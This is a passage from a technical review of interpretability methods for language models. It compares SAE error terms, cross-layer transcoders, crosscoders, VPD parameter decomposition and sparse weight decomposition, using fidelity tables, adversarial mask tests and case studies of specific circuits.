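SAE errors do more harm than changing the activation in a random direction. But follow-up studies that Engels and colleagues cite found that they do no more harm than moving the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Models are more sensitive to changes of this kind than to random ones, so SAEs probably don't introduce an unusual kind of damage. Still, the error lies along directions that affect the model's output, so it can't be ignored. Engels and colleagues found that this is true of both the linear and nonlinear parts of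 the error. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, an AI Safety Camp project, studied SAE error in a subject-verb agreement task. Gemma 2 2B is given the start of a sentence, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", and has to predict a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers built circuits from SAE latents and error terms. Removing the error terms in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance on the task, and did far more harm than removing those in the MLP and attention outputs.

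The researchers hypothesized that the errors contain intermediate steps of the computation that the SAEs had failed to learn. A commenter suggested instead that removing the error makes an activation so unlike a normal one that later layers can't process it. But when the researchers replaced only the error terms with those from a sentence requiring the other verb form, that form became more likely, so the errors probably hold some information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection, though both effects could be present. Running the test separately on the linear and nonlinear error would show whether the information lies in features that a larger SAE might learn.

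### What an exact graph leaves out

Errors can build up when transcoders replace several layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million latents. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

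Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw their graphs from a corrected version of the replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors it uses to rescale activations, and every MLP output. The corrected model reuses the patterns and factors as constants. At each token and layer, it also adds an error vector equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output. Its predictions then match the original model's exactly.

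They would match just as exactly if the transcoder had no latents. Its output would be zero, each error vector would equal the entire MLP output, and the graph would explain nothing about the MLP layers. An exact match is therefore not evidence of how much the latents explain. Measuring that requires comparing the latents' influence on the output with that of the error nodes.

The error nodes are also constants, so the corrected model matches the original on the unmodified input but can diverge from it when anything changes. Suppose an MLP layer writes three units of "France" when its input contains "Paris", and a transcoder latent writes only two. The error node adds the third. If "Paris" is removed from the layer's input, the layer and the latent both stop writing "France", but the error node still adds its one unit because nothing in the graph feeds into it.

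Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge elsewhere. They test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. The results mostly agreed qualitatively.

Even when a replacement model closely agrees with the original without any correction, it may not contain a small set of latents that explains a given behavior. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models store facts from one conversation and use them in another. In the smallest model (600 million parameters), the replacement model agreed with the original on the top token 98.7% of the time. The researchers then switched off the ten latents that seemed most involved in extracting facts. The effect on the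 probability of the model's answer differed by only 0.4 percentage points from the effect of switching off random latents. For deciding whether to add, change or delete a stored fact, the difference was 26 points. The replacement model was equally faithful in both cases, but only the decision had a small set of latents that clearly drove it.

### The Delta-component

VPD's parts sum exactly to the network's weights for a similar reason. Bushnaq and colleagues define the Delta-component of a matrix as the difference between that matrix and the sum of its learned subcomponents. The total would be exact even with no subcomponents, because the Delta-component would then be the entire matrix. This exactness is therefore uninformative by itself, as is the fact that a corrected transcoder graph reproduces the model.

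The Delta-component is much more constrained than an error node. An error node holds a new vector for every token and layer, and nothing links its value on one prompt to its value on the next. The Delta-component is a single matrix $\Delta$ that is the same for all text and always contributes $\Delta x$, so researchers can examine it once and know what it will do on every input.

VPD also treats a Delta-component as removable on every input, so the training loss would rise if it held a computation the model needed. The usual way of training a transcoder does not test its reconstruction error like this. The closest equivalent is training a dictionary on the model's predictions, because the model then runs without the reconstruction error throughout training.

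The linear part of an SAE's error equals a fixed matrix multiplied by the activation, so it has the same form as a Delta-component. Engels and colleagues suggest handling this part with a dense side channel, similar to the skip matrix in a skip transcoder. The nonlinear part has no equivalent in the decomposition of a single weight matrix, because whatever the subcomponents miss there is linear by construction. However, the neurons can turn a linear error in $W_{\text{in}}$ into a nonlinear error in the layer's output.

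In the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, the Delta-components are small. Their entries have a mean square of 0.0000024, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.0015. Removing them and measuring the change in predictions is a better test of their importance, because many small entries can add up to a large effect. Removing all 24 while keeping every subcomponent raises the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.72.

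### How much the sparse parts explain

That score is excellent, but it was measured with all the subcomponents switched on, which makes the decomposition hardly simpler than the original network. Scaling down or removing the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss. Only the first row below includes the Delta-components.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
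| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column expresses the loss as a percentage of the original model's training. Bushnaq and colleagues find the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the decomposed model. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 11.8% means that the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps.

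This measure makes small differences in loss look large, because a model's loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Here the first 0.01 of added loss lowers the measure by almost 18 percentage points, while the rise from 2.94 to 3.02 lowers it by fewer than four. The original model trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, a long run for its size, so the end of its training curve is probably very flat.

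The percentages may also be too high because the original model's learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, and loss usually improves as the rate comes down. A new model trained with 11.8% of the compute and its own complete learning rate schedule would probably reach a lower loss than the original had at step 11,800.

Few papers report compute recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other result, from Gao and colleagues, who recovered 10% when they replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with 8% to 27% for VPD, which decomposes every layer. The upper end of that range isn't a fair comparison, because it comes from the random masks, which on average leave half of each unimportant subcomponent in place, whereas an SAE's inactive latents contribute nothing. The comparable figures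 for VPD are 8% to 12%, about the same as the SAE's.

Even then, the models are too different for the comparison to mean much. VPD decomposes every layer, which is harder than decomposing one, but its four-layer model may be far easier to describe than GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. It shows only that VPD's sparse account isn't obviously worse than a large SAE's was in 2024. Both lose most of what the later stages of training added to the models.

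The table also shows where VPD's unexplained computation is. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23. About 0.01 of that comes from removing the Delta-components. The other 0.22 comes from removing subcomponents that VPD found but marked as unimportant, which at a typical token are about 9,800 of the 10,000 live subcomponents. Each may matter very little, but together they account for nearly all of the increase. A small Delta-component therefore doesn't show that the sparse account is nearly complete.

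If the unimportant subcomponents contributed only interference from superposition, which is noise from the model's point of view, removing them all should leave the predictions about as good as before, or slightly better. The rise of 0.22 suggests that some of them do useful work. (It's also possible that later layers have adapted to the average amount of interference and do worse without it.)

Training against an adversary reduced this problem. A control run with the same settings but no adversarial term had a much higher loss when the unimportant subcomponents were almost entirely removed.

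### Searching for damaging removals

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is only one of the combinations that VPD is supposed to allow. For a harsher test, Bushnaq and colleagues gave an adversary a batch of 128 texts and let it choose how much of each unimportant subcomponent to keep. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.

| Adversary's search steps | KL divergence |
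|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks, the divergence is about 0.24. A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, the adversary makes the model's predictions worse than these uniform ones. At 320 steps the model gives high probability to wrong tokens, even though the adversary has changed only subcomponents that VPD allowed it to remove at least in part.

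Transcoders have no comparable score, because an inactive latent contributes nothing that could be removed. The result still undermines a central claim for VPD, because if parts marked as unimportant can change the output this much, a list of the important parts doesn't fully determine what the model will do.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an adversary that exploits interference can ruin even a good decomposition. They accept that the unused circuits producing this interference contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They think a much shorter description is worth this loss of faithfulness.

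They care more about the removals that people are likely to make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents important in texts about biology. The set of subcomponents removed is very unlikely to match the pattern of interference on an unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that text.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that researchers group subcomponents into larger components only after training. If two subcomponents of the same component cancel each other on some input, nobody would want to remove only one of them. The adversary can, so the test may be stricter than it needs to be. They don't know how much this matters in practice.

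The reply is a convincing argument against demanding perfect scores, but it doesn't fully excuse these scores. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 texts, which was meant to limit it to systematic faults. But it had at least one number to adjust for each of 38,912 subcomponents, which may be enough freedom to exploit accidents of those particular texts. Researchers could test this by applying the settings from one batch to fresh text. If the divergence fell back to around 0.24, most of the damage would come from noise, and if it stayed near 40, the decomposition would have a serious flaw.

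Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that much higher robustness is possible and call their adversary fairly primitive.

For editing, it may be enough that the edited model behaves well on a wide range of ordinary text, which researchers can check directly. Combining explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model requires more. Doing so means switching on every subcomponent that is important for any of the texts, including, on each text, many that VPD marked as unimportant there. These come in related groups, which random masks almost never reproduce and an adversary might not choose either. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest having the adversary concentrate on sums of the subcomponents that are important for other texts in the same batch, which would test the combinations that a global explanation of the model depends on.

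## Computation spread across layers and attention heads

An SAE latent belongs to one place in a network, a per-layer transcoder latent to one MLP layer, and a subcomponent to one weight matrix. None of these contains the whole of a computation that the network builds up over several layers or carries out with several attention heads. Activation methods can let one latent cover many layers, while parameter decomposition keeps subcomponents small and groups them after training.

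### One latent for many layers

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder partly because a network may spread a single step over two consecutive layers. If the second layer doesn't use what the first adds to the residual stream, the two work in parallel, like halves of one wider layer. A dictionary trained on just one of them would capture only half of a feature they compute together.

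The other reason is that SAEs trained separately at different layers learn duplicate latents for the same feature. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present at five consecutive points in the residual stream, and the MLP layers combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three points. Separate SAEs at the five points would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents in total, while an ideal crosscoder would learn three. Most of the links between the 13 latents would only show that a feature had persisted from one point to the next.

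A crosscoder computes one list of latent strengths from all the layers and uses it to rebuild each of them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\ell}.$$

Here $a^{\ell}(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own decoder, so a latent can point in a different direction at each layer and still count as one feature. This freedom was useful in an 18-layer language model, where most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually, while their directions changed considerably across layers. One would expect a gradual build-up if several layers share a step of the computation, but it could also mean that one layer computes the feature and later layers amplify it.

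Lindsey and colleagues compared this crosscoder with 18 SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's activations at a given error. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning it reads every layer at once. Its latents can therefore depend on late layers while helping to rebuild early ones, which makes it poorly suited to tracing cause and effect. Two other designs restrict which layers a latent can read.

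| Design | Each latent reads | Each latent helps rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | the residual stream at every layer | the residual stream at every layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | the residual stream at one layer | the residual stream there and at all later layers |
| Strictly causal crosscoder (the cross-layer transcoder) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

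(The things compared needn't be layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a model taken during training.)

In a cross-layer transcoder, the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from latents at that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

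where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. A latent that reads at the third of ten layers has eight decoder directions, one for each layer from the third to the tenth.

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. If a latent at layer 10 depends on a feature that first appeared at layer 1, a cross-layer transcoder can link the two directly, whereas a chain of SAEs would pass the influence through a copy of the feature at each layer in between. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, and ends at latents that promote "DAG".

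### Links that skip a step

A direct link is accurate only if the layers in between carry or amplify the feature without otherwise changing it. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal description from a dictionary with such links probably differs from what the model actually computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a Boolean toy network and attributes it to the sparsity penalty.

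The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use grows with a latent's strength multiplied by the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a faithful transcoder has one latent for each step. If every strength is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1, the lengths for these two latents add up to 2. A shortcut latent that reads A and writes both B and C has a combined length of only $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty also levels off for large values, where each active latent adds about the same amount however many layers it writes to, so the penalty for the shortcut can be half as large.

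The two versions give the same output on ordinary text but imply different effects for interventions. Suppressing B in the real network makes C disappear, but a graph built from the shortcut latent predicts that C will stay.

The evidence from language models is indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

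Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could also come from the harmless removal of duplicates. If a network computes a feature early and amplifies it in ten later layers, a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent it once, at the layer where it first appears. Removing duplicates and skipping steps both move latents towards the start of the network, so the latents' positions can't distinguish between them. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different groups.

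A reader who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 summed the decoder lengths layer by layer, which removes the discount in the example above. The spread of active latents across layers hardly changed, so the discount may not be the main cause. The latents also don't always concentrate in early layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on image models with 12 layers. For tokens that represent patches of the image, each MLP output depended mostly on latents from its own layer. The outputs depended on latents from many layers only for a special token that summarises the whole image.

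*Unfaithful Circuits* reports a more direct case from Gemma's recall of the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders had abstract latents that fired on varied prompts and could steer the model, but the cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to them. One commenter thought this might be an isolated miss. It would help to have more cases and a test that suppresses the missing feature in Gemma and compares the result with the cross-layer graph's prediction.

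### Grouping subcomponents after training

VPD can't skip a layer in this way, because each subcomponent stays inside its own matrix. To decide which subcomponents belong together, Bushnaq and colleagues use minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. They sort the subcomponents into $k$ groups and calculate

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big).$$

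Here $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which group $i$ is active, and a group is active if any of its members has an importance above 0.01. Picking one group out of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The rank $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group, and $\alpha$ sets how much each of them adds to the description length. Larger groups mean fewer groups to list at each token, but every member of an active group must be described even when only one is needed.

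Suppose there are 8,192 groups, so naming one takes 13 bits. Two subcomponents are each active on 100 tokens and share 90 of them.

| | Active tokens, summed over groups | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 200 | $200\,(13 + \alpha) = 2600 + 200\alpha$ |
| Merged | 110 | $110\,(13 + 2\alpha) = 1430 + 220\alpha$ |

Merging is cheaper when $20\alpha < 1170$, or $\alpha < 58.5$. In general, if two equally common subcomponents are active together on a fraction $q$ of the tokens where either given one is active, they merge when

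$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2} .$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is $9 \times 6.5 = 58.5$ again, and with $q = 0.5$ it falls to 6.5. (The paper's formula for the cost of a merge uses a symbol that it defines as the number of tokens the two parts share. The rule follows only if the symbol stands for the number on which at least one of them is active, 110 in this example.)

The formula is less likely to merge a general subcomponent with a specific one. If one is active on 1,000 tokens and the other on only 100 of those tokens, the formula favors merging them only when $\alpha$ is below about 1.4. Setting $\alpha$ to 10 would therefore merge the first pair but keep this pair separate, which seems sensible.

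The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the five or so merges that give the lowest value of the objective, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

The main limitation is that the algorithm compares activity only at the same token. Attention connects different tokens, so the two halves of an attention mechanism may never be active at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues mention induction heads, whose query and key parts might never take part in the same computation at the same token.

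Conversely, the formula will tend to merge any two subcomponents that are active on almost every token, even if they are unrelated, because they will share almost all of their tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. One exception is a component with one subcomponent in the second layer's value matrix and two in the third's, all of which matter mainly on opening angle brackets. These look like one mechanism spanning two layers, though each layer could be responding to the symbol for separate reasons, and the paper doesn't report removing all three subcomponents together to test this. Researchers grouped the parts by hand in toy models with multi-layer mechanisms, so components that span layers remain almost untested in language models.

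### A query and a key across several heads

The two approaches differ most in how they treat attention. In each head, a query matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's vector into a query, and a key matrix $W_K$ turns each available token's vector into a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

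A transcoder imitates a layer that processes each token separately, so it can't imitate an attention layer, which combines information across tokens. VPD works on attention layers without changes because it splits weight matrices, which attention layers also have. In the 67-million-parameter model, each layer has six heads, and the query matrix stacks one block of 128 rows for each head. The write vector of a query subcomponent therefore has 128 entries for each head, so one subcomponent can affect all six heads.

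Leaving out the Delta-components and a constant scale factor, the score in head $h$ between a token $t$ and a token $t'$ that lies $\tau$ places earlier is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\;\big(U^{h}_{Q,c}\cdot R_\tau\, U^{h}_{K,c'}\big)\;(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'}) .$$

The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its subcomponent. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and measures how well the two write vectors line up in that head after the distance-dependent rotation $R_\tau$. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which gives 720 pairs.

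One of these pairs, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, makes the model attend to the previous token. Many language models have a head that mainly does this. In this model, one head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several neighbouring heads also attend to it, though less. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two subcomponents have the largest weights in their matrices, and that these weights are spread over several heads. The query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%.

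Parts that are nearly always active can still pick out one token, because the middle factor changes with distance. For example, if the write vectors lay in a plane, lined up at a distance of one token, and turned apart by 30 degrees with each further token, their dot product would be 1 at a distance of one, 0.5 at three, 0 at four and −1 at seven. The real vectors turn in many such planes, at different speeds. For this pair, the result is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back, in several heads.

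Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the pair by removing query subcomponent 316, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to average attention. They also subtracted only this pair's term from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate.

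The second test is better evidence, for two reasons. In the first test, removing most other query subcomponents could hardly change an average over all tokens, because each matters at only a fraction of them. Query 316 also works with more than one key subcomponent. With key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Removing the query disturbs both behaviours, while subtracting the pair's term isolates one of them.

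A single subcomponent covers several heads partly because of the method. If six heads read the same direction, their six rank-one pieces stack into one rank-one matrix, so VPD is penalized for one part instead of six. The finding shows that the heads share a read direction, which could easily be missed by inspecting them one at a time, but not that they depend on one another. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what the heads copy, and found that the parts of the residual stream they copy from overlap about as little as they would for random matrices, or slightly less. They take this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information from the same previous token. A head can carry only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so using several would let the model copy more.

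A third behaviour is located mostly in one head. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most forms of "be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "it is" or "there are". Two key subcomponents respond to those earlier words. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage may attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

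### Attention from the activation side

Because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns constant, their graphs can show what a head copies from one token to another, but not why it attended to the token it copied from. In the acronym example, "National" has little influence in the graph. They suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues later extended cross-layer transcoder graphs to attention layers. This is possible because an attention score is a product of two linear functions of the residual stream. If a sum of latent directions approximates each token's vector, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents, much as it does for pairs of subcomponents, plus terms for reconstruction error. This split can explain why a given head attended to a given token. Bushnaq and colleagues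 object that it doesn't divide the layer into working parts that may span heads. A pair of latents can have a term in every head, but neither latent is a removable piece of the query or key matrix.

One can also train a sparse dictionary on an attention layer's combined output. Its latents can span heads because that output is a sum over them. The latents describe what information arrived at a token, but not which token it came from or why. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues considered pairing weakly causal crosscoders for attention outputs with strictly causal ones for MLP outputs, or building an interpretable substitute for the attention layer, but they did not yet have results for either approach.

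VPD has an advantage here because it applies one method to both kinds of layer and returns parts that researchers can delete from the weights. So far, the detailed evidence comes from one layer of one small model.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced two predictions through the whole model. In one, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find the subcomponents responsible, they kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importances, making them as small as possible while the model still predicted "her" at that position. This left 150 subcomponents with random and adversarial masks, and six with the importances themselves as masks.

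The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four of them carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP layer and the fourth attention layer. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The table gives the probability of "her" when only the chosen subcomponents are treated as important.

| Treatment of the subcomponents | Six-part graph | 150-part graph |
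|---|---|---|
| Scaled by their importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts of the unimportant ones restored | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| An adversary chooses the amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, and they also work on "The lady lost" when only they are switched on. But they don't suppress the rest of the model, which contains paths that lead to other words. A researcher who stopped at the first row would have a simple explanation that leaves out most of the computation.

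The larger graph is better but has its own bias. It gives "her" a probability near 1, while the model's own probability was much lower. This is because the search rewarded a high probability for the right answer instead of a match with the model's output, so nothing favored keeping the parts of the model that lowered that probability. The adversary also took only four steps, so a search with a stronger adversary might have kept more than 150. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret only the strongest paths in the graph.

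Comparing related prompts is a useful check. The larger graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the princess graph's 150 at the same positions. When the model runs on the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, it produces "his". This suggests that the model produces male pronouns by default and switches only when there is evidence for another pronoun, a hypothesis that the princess prompt alone would not have raised.

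The second case shows a computation with steps in several layers. After an opening angle bracket and "u, v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer carries forward information about the open bracket. This helps trigger a query in the third layer for an earlier opening bracket, and attention there retrieves more detail about the bracket's type. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer cuts the probability to 0.015. Removing those in the third layer cuts it to 0.02, and the model then favours other kinds of closing bracket.

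When Bushnaq and colleagues instead removed the second-layer outputs from the graph, the result depended on which masks they used. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the effect in the real model. With the importances as masks, it stayed at about 1, as if the second layer's attention didn't matter. This resembles the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut, because a shorter route is enough in the simplified network even though the real model relies on the longer one.

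A large effect can also be misleading. Removing one attention output subcomponent in the fourth layer destroys the bracket prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of activations. Removing the other relevant output subcomponents in that layer lowers the bracket's probability only to 0.498.

Case studies like these can show that a particular route exists and that a prediction depends on it, but they can't show how often a method finds such routes, since the researchers chose the prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that a surprising number of the model's roughly 10,000 subcomponents deal with closing brackets and similar marks, perhaps because this is one of the few tasks a model of this size can do well. They had also trained cross-layer transcoders on the same model, but they don't trace either prompt with them in the paper, so the cases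 don't compare the two approaches.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked their editing example for its convenience. The model has a few subcomponents that respond almost only to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon used for eyes. They changed the output of one of these subcomponents so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised "o". They then compared this edit with ordinary fine-tuning of a small add-on to the same matrix. Fine-tuning on 10 examples did less damage to nearby text than the manual edit but more to text in general. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did less damage to both than the manual edit.

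## Circuit tests at matched accuracy on GPT-2 and Qwen

Bushnaq and colleagues traced their two prompts only through VPD's subcomponents. Comparing the circuits that different methods find requires running the same tasks through each method. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, using GPT-2 small and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They propose a third method and use transcoders and VPD as baselines, so they aren't neutral, although they developed neither baseline.

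### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices with many zeros. In the notation used for VPD,

$$Wx \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} (v_i \cdot x)\,u_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the read vector of unit $i$ and $u_i$ is its write vector. This is VPD's sum without the masks or the Delta-component. No network decides which units are on, so all of them contribute at every token, and SWD discards whatever part of $W$ they fail to reproduce. The sparsity is in the vectors. Each nonzero entry in $v_i$ connects the unit to one input coordinate, and each nonzero entry in $u_i$ connects it to one output coordinate.

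The idea comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which describes language models trained from scratch with most of their weights at zero. In one of these models, the first MLP layer detects quotation marks and their type, and a later attention layer copies the type forward so the model can close the quotation correctly. The circuit is small enough to draw weight by weight. But Yan and colleagues estimate that such models require 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with similar abilities, so they look for sparse connections in an already trained model instead.

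The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries in the factors and minimises the squared error in the matrix's output on a small sample of text. Its algorithm, which comes from work on compressing models, alternately adjusts each factor while holding the other fixed. A variant uses no text and minimises the squared error in the weights themselves. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the version fitted to text had a larger error in the weights (41.5% of their overall size, compared with 36.6% for the version fitted to the weights) but preserved the model's predictions better.

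The main GPT-2 test uses $W_{\text{out}}$ from the ninth layer, which maps 3,072 neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. SWD represents this matrix with 768 units. When the units together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the average unit reads from about 1,344 neurons and writes to about 192 dimensions, for a total of 1,536 connections. These units are sparse only in comparison with a VPD subcomponent or a transcoder latent for the same matrix, which has 3,840 connections.

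SWD normally has as many units as the smaller of the matrix's dimensions, so, like singular value decomposition, it couldn't find all five mechanisms in the two-dimensional toy model.

### Matching the loss first

If one replacement is a worse copy of the matrix than another, their circuits describe different computations. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the same matrix with each method, measured the rise in cross-entropy loss before removing any units, and set a limit of 0.001 on the difference in loss between the replacements they compared. These are the replacements for the GPT-2 matrix:

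| Replacement | Units | Tokens used | Rise in loss | Connections per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, half the nonzero entries | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 1,536 on average |
| SWD, a quarter of them | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0083 | 768 on average |
| Smaller transcoder | 3,072 | 2.0 million | 0.0005 | 3,840 |
| Larger transcoder | 12,288 | 2.0 million | 0.0010 | 3,840 |
| Modified VPD | 3,072 | 4.2 million | 0.0009 | 3,840 |

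The second row misses the limit, and Yan and colleagues include it only as a sparser reference.

SWD uses less than 1% as much text as the others. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, it needed 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, while the others used between 4 and 34 million. SWD starts from the weights and has no gate to learn, which helps explain the difference. Singular value decomposition copies a matrix exactly with no text. Transcoders and VPD also have to learn which few parts to use at each token. The matching rule doesn't account for this because it compares only losses, not the number of units in use.

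The original form of VPD never reached the loss required for the comparison, even though Yan and colleagues trained it on up to 1.64 billion tokens for the single GPT-2 matrix and up to 1 billion for a whole MLP layer. They attribute this to its objective, which is based on the model's final predictions instead of the matrix's own output. But VPD also had the highest KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which its objective is meant to reduce, so something else must have gone wrong too.

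VPD's settings are one possible explanation for the failure. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD's sparsity penalty is often too weak or too strong, leaving far too many or too few components active. A weaker penalty might have lowered the loss but left more components active. The loss limit was also much stricter than any VPD had met before. On its developers' own model, even partly removing the unimportant subcomponents raised the loss by at least 0.13, although that was with 24 matrices decomposed at once. The failure suggests that VPD may not work well on one matrix of another model without much tuning, but it doesn't show that VPD can't reach this accuracy.

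For the circuit tests, Yan and colleagues used a modified version of VPD. It keeps the rank-one components and a network that predicts their importances, but it minimises the squared error in the matrix's output plus a penalty on the importances. It uses the importances themselves as the masks, a shortcut that Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately avoid, and has no random or adversarial masks. It is unclear whether the components still have to add up to the weights, because a summary table in the paper lists parameter reconstruction among VPD's objectives but the settings for this version don't include it. The modified version is closer to a transcoder with a separate gate, so the circuit results provide little evidence about VPD as its developers define it.

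### Keeping units and removing them

The tests on GPT-2 used four tasks. In greater-than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. In indirect-object identification, it has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the docstring task, it has to predict the next argument name in the description of a Python function, and in the pronoun task, it has to predict a pronoun that matches a person's name. The greater-than and pronoun examples come from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which introduced a method for finding circuits among a model's existing parts.

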